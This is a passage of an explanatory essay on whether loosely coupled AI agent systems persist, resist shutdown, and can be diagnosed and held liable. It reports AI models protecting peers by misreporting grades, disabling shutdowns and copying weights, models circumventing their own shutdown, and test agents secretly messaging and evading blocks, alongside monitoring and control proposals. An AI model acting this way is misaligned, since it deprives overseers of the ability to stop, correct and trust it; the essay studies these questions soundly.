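A set of copies is hard to stop even if each one is easy to stop, provided that the owner's attempts succeed or fail independently. If all 20 copies run on one cloud account, closing the account stops them all, so the protection from redundancy depends as much on who controls the shared infrastructure as on the number of copies.

Groups of agents can also replace parts they lose. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI hacking incident, the agent that founded the message board handed its work to a successor when its computing budget ran low, and other agents risked their own chances of success to help the group. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the agents found another way to communicate after OpenAI blocked their messages. But most of these agents had the same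 represented goal, to get a passing score, so the incident is evidence that a group can persist without a central planner, not that it can persist without any goal.

### Selection

Traits that make a composite harder to stop will become more common among those still running, even if no composite changes. Suppose 1,000 composites are in use, half of them easy to stop and half hard, and each month owners stop 20% of the remaining easy ones but only 2% of the remaining hard ones. After a year, about 34 easy ones (500 × 0.8¹²) and about 392 hard ones (500 × 0.98¹²) are left, so the hard ones have gone from 50% of the total to 92%.

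Unlike selection among firms, which favors profit, selection among software systems favors anything that makes a shutdown less likely. In Drexler's view, software best avoids being shut down by providing a valuable service without disrupting its own operation. If he is right, most of the systems that survive will be useful. Others may survive because nobody notices what they do, or because the employee who set them up has left and nobody else knows how to turn them off.

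This kind of filtering can only keep forms of resistance that already exist. For resistance to build up, owners would also have to copy the longest-running composites and modify the copies. No one appears to have measured how strongly selection acts on deployed composites, so its importance is a guess.

### Dependence

People may also keep a composite running because they depend on it. Suppose the shop's suppliers start to plan deliveries around the forecaster's numbers, and the warehouse connects its own software to the price setter. Replacing the three tools would have cost $1,000 in the first month, but after two years it costs $60,000. If the ink strategy loses the shop $2,000 a month in goodwill, a replacement would have paid for itself in two weeks at the start but now takes two and a half years. An owner who is short of cash may never make the change.

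Users sometimes defend an AI system out of attachment. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because users protested. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protest delayed its removal by about six months. GPT-4o is a single model, but users could defend a composite system in the same way.

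People who depend on the composite can also do the planning that it lacks. A supplier who relies on the forecaster can foresee that the owner might replace it, argue against the decision and offer to share the cost of keeping it. These people then defend the composite against new threats, even though none of its components responds to them.

### Organizations that outlast their members

Human organizations are the best-tested example of a composite that persists while its parts are replaced. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 US government organizations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973, by which time most of their original staff must have left. But David Lewis, another political scientist, found that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. Companies fare worse, with about half of the publicly traded ones in North America disappearing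 within roughly a decade, often because another company buys them.

An organization can also outlast its original goal. The American charity now known as the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. A vaccine arrived in 1955, and in 1958 the charity turned to birth defects instead of closing.

The reason this happens in organizations doesn't apply to composites. An organization's staff have salaries, careers and reputations to lose, so they look for reasons to keep it open and can plan how to. If the shop stops selling kettles, the price setter doesn't search for another product to justify its place. A composite would therefore probably try less hard to survive than a bureaucracy does. It may still be better able to endure, because a new copy of a program can be installed in seconds, while a new employee takes months to learn a job.

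The gap would narrow if components had some stake in one another's survival. Several experiments from 2026 bear on this.

### Experiments on models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave AI models routine office jobs that would lead to another model's shutdown if done honestly. In one job, the model had to grade a second model's failing work. In another, it had to clear a server that held the second model's weights, the numbers that define it. No one told the first model to protect the second. It knew the second model only from a record of their past games, which showed the second model to be cooperative, mixed or uncooperative.

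All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected another model by misreporting results, disabling its shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. They did this more for cooperative peers, but also did it for uncooperative ones. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and explain why.

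A model might also inflate grades for reasons unrelated to a shutdown. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate at which it inflated grades when no shutdown was at stake (see the supplement to their follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*). If a model inflated 60 of 100 grades under threat of a shutdown and 15 of 100 otherwise, the effect would be 45 percentage points.

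A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found effects in the same direction as the original study in most scenarios, but not always of the same size. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again. The behavior is therefore real, but a rate such as 99.7% applies only to one version of one model in one setting.

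### Why the models did it

*Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), published by Berkeley RDI, the center behind the research, uses "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behavior and doesn't claim that the models have genuine intent. The models may have been role-playing. The experiments were set at a fictional company named OpenBrain, which is also the name of the leading AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers. A model that recognized the name might have continued that story. The follow-up study's design includes trials with real company names, which would test this.

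Conflicting instructions are another possibility, and they explain much of the earlier evidence that models resist their *own* shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a list of problems and announced partway through that the next request would shut the model down. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test by Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers explained how to comply. They also stopped when told that a more capable system would replace them, although a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted harder.

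This explanation works less well for the protection of peers. The assigned job led to the other model's shutdown, so a model trying to finish its job should have protected its peer less. The model might still have assumed that the company would want to keep a valuable file. The follow-up study checks for this with trials that replace the weights with a customer database, and with a policy stating that the company needs neither the weights nor the database.

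The models may also have overextended a rule against harming people. The replication supports this explanation, because the four models tested protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as a model facing shutdown. That makes loyalty to other AI systems an unlikely cause, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two rates are equal.

Finally, the models may have a real disposition to protect those they have worked with. When Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it almost always acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions, and it gave a justification. This is evidence against simple misunderstanding, but a model playing a role could write the same thing. A broad reluctance to cause harm fits the present evidence best, and that reluctance might itself be a real disposition.

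If each component shields its neighbors, whatever the motive, the composite resists shutdown even though no component protects itself or has the survival of the whole as a goal. Belonging to a group may also make a component more likely to protect itself. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had information about a peer and in 1% when it didn't. But the peer in these experiments was little more than an entry in a file, and no one appears to have tested whether the components of a working team protect one another in this way. The tendency might also weaken as models improve, since larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally showed less of it, though not at every increase in size.

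### When persistence alone is dangerous

The danger in the classic argument requires a planner, so persistence without self-protection isn't enough to create it. Redundancy and selection can make a shutdown slow and expensive, but a determined owner can keep looking for the remaining copies, which won't respond to the search by hiding.

When harm accumulates, a composite that goes unnoticed can do more damage than one that resists shutdown. Suppose two composites each do $1,000 of damage a week. One resists shutdown, which alerts its owner in the first week, and keeps running for another ten weeks, doing $11,000 of damage in total. The other never resists, but its owner takes a year to notice anything wrong, so it does $52,000. The comparison would reverse if the first composite could use those ten weeks to become impossible to stop, so planned resistance remains the worse danger in a very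 capable system.

The skeptics are mostly right that a composite without a planner won't defend itself the way a unified agent might, although the experiments on peers make this less certain for teams of language models. But it doesn't follow that the composite won't last. Dependence is the strongest counterexample, because the people who rely on a composite can do its planning, and they may keep it running even after its owner has learned how to shut it down.

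## Whether incoherent composites are harder to predict, correct and hold accountable

An owner who can't easily switch a composite off needs to predict what it will do, fix it when it goes wrong and settle who pays for the damage. Skeptics of the classic argument expect these tasks to be easier without a unified goal, because people can inspect and replace the parts. Their opponents reply that studying the parts explains too little, because many of a composite's failures come from interactions between them.

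### Predicting with and without a goal

An observer who knows little about a system except its goal can still predict a lot about what it will do. Anyone who knows that a chess program plays to win can predict that it will beat a beginner, even if they can't predict its moves. Similarly, the owner of the household-goods shop could predict that an orchestrator planning for ten years of profit would try to keep the shop open.

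Predicting an agent's behavior from its goal works only if the observer knows the goal, and a capable agent has a reason to hide a goal its overseers would object to. The agent may behave well as long as its overseers can correct it, so a long record of good behavior is weak evidence about what it will do later.

A composite without a planner has no such plan to conceal. The shop's vendors can tell anyone what the three metrics are. The kettle routine, though incoherent, repeats so regularly that the owner could predict the next price rise. But individual components can still hide things, as OpenAI's test agents did when they passed messages on an unauthorized board.

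If a composite's errors are mostly scatter, as high error-incoherence implies, people may be able to predict how many runs will fail even though they can't predict which ones. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 orders a year and gets each one wrong with a probability of 1%. If the errors are independent, the owner can expect about 100 wrong orders a year and will rarely see fewer than 80 or more than 120. If instead there is a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that ruins every order, the average is still 100, but each year will have either none or 10,000. Connecting components tends to make their errors less independent, and the owner may not find out how much less until something goes wrong.

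### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, fell by about 9%, with most of the drop coming in a few minutes. Many of the traders were programs that belonged to rival firms and followed their own rules.

According to the official findings quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

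That rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but fast trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. The official report found that they traded about 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Suppose the program sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands. If the fast firms pass contracts around until the volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though nobody wants to hold more of them. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out this loop, in which rising volume made the program sell faster.

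By 2:45 p.m., buy orders for the futures had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The trouble spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it. They found that the fastest traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had before, but slower market makers did not. An analyst who had studied the fast traders beforehand could therefore have predicted their behavior correctly without predicting the crash.

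Explaining the crash took far longer than the crash itself. Regulators released a preliminary report after 12 days, according to the *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). (The SEC regulates share trading in the US, and the CFTC regulates futures markets.) The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the full findings to September 30, almost five months after the crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

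Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader (CFTC, 2015). His program allegedly placed four to six very large sell orders at a time, kept them away from the best price so that they stayed visible but unfilled, and canceled nearly all of them. The complaint alleged that the program had run for more than two hours before the fall, with close to $200 million of orders pushing prices down. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and to spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel. The plea did not settle how much he had contributed to the crash.

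Nobody foresaw what the programs would do together, but investigators reconstructed most of it from trading records within five months. They took much longer to charge the one participant with a concealed aim. This fits the skeptics' view that hidden goals are harder to uncover than unplanned interactions, although a market of competitors is a much looser composite than an orchestrator and its helpers.

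### Finding the part to fix

The futures stopped falling when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, before anyone knew what had caused the fall. An owner can add a similar safeguard to a composite, such as a limit on how many prices the shop may change in an hour.

A composite is easier to repair than a unified agent once its owner knows which component is at fault, because the owner can replace a bad forecaster and keep the other components. In a unified agent, the faulty goal may be hard to separate from the agent's skills, and the agent may resist the repair. But finding the faulty component in a composite is difficult, and a lasting repair usually requires it.

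In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to trace a failure to the agent and step that caused it, using 184 failures from 127 agent teams. Three experts labeled each failure's *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labeling took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

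The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors by reading the whole log at once, by reading it one step at a time, or by repeatedly splitting it in half and choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step with the error was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost always missed that step.

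Later methods have done much better on the same collection. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o. They had it trace the final mistake back through the steps that led to it, look for loops in which agents repeated themselves, and pick up to four possible causes. It then judged whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with ordinary prompts.

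| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

In the second row, GPT-4o did not have the correct answer to the team's task, and on short logs it found the step less often than random guessing would. The scores in the last row are less exact than they look, because those for long logs are all multiples of 1/28 and so probably come from only 28 failures.

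The improvement is large, but Opus 5 still picks the wrong step in almost two thirds of long logs. Models' internal activity may also contain information about the right step that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labeled examples, but the result suggests that some of the remaining errors come from how models answer.

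Better records also make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that the original logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. They judged that in at least 21% of cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from such logs. With full records of 220 new failures, their standard method found the right step 30.3% of the time, up from 17% with outputs alone. Rerunning the team of agents from a suspected step raised this to 33.3%.

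An owner with many failures to learn from can decide which component to improve first without diagnosing every failure correctly. In the hand-built team, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent most often at fault, even though they were often wrong about single failures.

### Failures with more than one cause

Even a perfect diagnostic tool would need a rule for what counts as the cause. Suppose the shop's forecaster invents a surge in demand for kettles, and a checker meant to catch such errors approves the forecast. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the forecaster is responsible, because its error came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. By Chen and colleagues' definition, the checker is responsible, because the shop could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)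 argues that several such answers can be valid at once.

Components may usually share responsibility for a failure. *AUDITA* (2026) planted faults in systems in which some components solve math problems and another combines the results. Very few failures with a single planted fault were expected to have joint causes, but a solver and the combining component were both responsible in 138 of 145 bad outcomes. The count depends partly on a rule that holds components responsible for neglecting a duty, and it would be lower under other rules.

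If several components share the cause of a failure, replacing one of them may not fix it. For example, a shop that replaces only its forecaster still has a checker that approves invented demand figures.

### General capability with no moment of arrival

People can also fail to correct a system because they haven't noticed how capable it has become. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes them and an orchestrator writes the summary, but none of them could produce the report alone.

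Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect such networks because cheap specialists are good enough for most tasks and standard protocols let agents find and use one another's skills. General capability could build up slowly or appear suddenly after someone introduces a better orchestrator. People might fill the remaining gaps by doing narrow tasks for a network that sets its own objectives.

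A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network of this kind, so there may be no clear moment at which it becomes general. The main sign would be that groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. Another warning sign would be what they call an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Since the change may be continuous, they recommend watching trends as well as fixed thresholds.

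Their proposed defense has four layers:

- **Market design.** Agents trade inside a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner and may have to post a bond, which it forfeits if it causes harm. Circuit breakers slow or halt activity that grows too fast.
- **Baseline agent safety.** Before entering the market, each agent must show that it resists manipulation and stops on command. Stopping it must also stop any work it has delegated to others.
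- **Monitoring and oversight.** People and software look for collusion and sudden jumps in ability. The thresholds stay hidden and change over time, because agents could otherwise stay just below them.
- **Regulation.** Liability rules, safety standards and insurance give owners a reason to prevent harm, and other rules limit how much power or computing one group of agents can accumulate.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could control visible transactions instead of aligning an opaque mind. The argument is good for systems whose agents interact only through the market. But OpenAI's agents built their own message board, and copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A market of agents is valuable because it can affect the outside world,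 but every connection to that world also gives the agents a possible way out of the market.

The layers, like a group of critics, protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If all four rely on the same activity log, for example, none will detect an event that the log omits.

Progress in single models has weakened one reason to expect a patchwork of specialized models. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By November 2026, public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, according to the AI evaluator METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). A single general model may therefore arrive first, although cheaper specialized models could still do much of the work.

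### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible, which political theorists call the *problem of many hands*. Organizations reduce it through a chain of command, in which managers answer for what their staff do. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that teams of AI agents lack this remedy because an orchestrator has authority but sees little of its helpers' reasoning, and each helper controls its own task without knowing the context.

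Knowing which agent caused a loss isn't enough to determine who is accountable for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats who authorized an agent's action as a separate question. The shop's owner might find that the price setter charged too much and still not know whether the price came from an employee's instruction, the orchestrator's request or the vendor's default settings.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) raises the possibility that some AI systems could themselves be responsible. List points out that companies and AI systems can both have beliefs and goals, and act on them, without being human. In *Group Agency* (2011), which sets out their theory of group agents, List and Pettit say a responsible agent must also face morally significant choices, be able to judge the options and control which one it takes. They think companies can meet these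 conditions, and List tentatively extends the idea to AI.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else has arranged to take on the liability. The second option matters most for incoherent composites, because they are the least likely to qualify as agents. List does not count the pedestrians on a street as a group agent, since treating them as one explains nothing about their behavior. A shop whose components keep undoing one another's work may not qualify as an agent for the same reason, which would leave only people to hold responsible.

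Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List names as opponents, argue that neither robots nor groups can be morally responsible. In their view, a robot's history undermines its autonomy even if it has every ability that moral agency requires, because engineers gave it its values. A more practical objection is that blaming a composite could protect its maker and leave the victim unpaid, since a composite normally owns nothing. A company, by contrast, has assets with which to pay its victims, and its shareholders lose money when it does. Making someone with money liable for the composite solves this problem, but then it hardly matters whether the composite was responsible.

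### Who pays under the law

Courts can assign liability without deciding whether an AI system is an agent. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

Suppose a home heating system contains a frost forecaster made by another company, and a family's pipes burst after the system misses a frost. The system's manufacturer is liable if the system was defective. The forecaster's maker is also liable if the manufacturer had included or approved the forecaster and a defect in it made the system defective. If both companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. But the forecaster's maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect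 came from the system's overall design or from the manufacturer's instructions.

The directive also lets a court presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that it is likely. The family then doesn't have to identify the exact step that went wrong.

These rules fit less well when nobody manufactured the whole system, as when the shop's owner connected three vendors' tools. A vendor still cannot ignore likely combinations, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with its own. But the directive covers injuries and damage to consumers' property and data, not purely financial losses, so customers who overpaid for ink could not use it to recover their money.

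California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the shop's vendors and to its owner. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. Because a vendor can still blame another vendor's program, finding the component that failed remains important.

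The proposed SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Such a rule is easier to apply when one model takes a clearly harmful action, such as breaking into another company's servers, than when the harm comes from a combination of actions, as it did in the news team. The news team's agents at least had the same developer, because they were copies of one model, but the shop's three programs came from three vendors, each of which could show that its own program had followed its metric.
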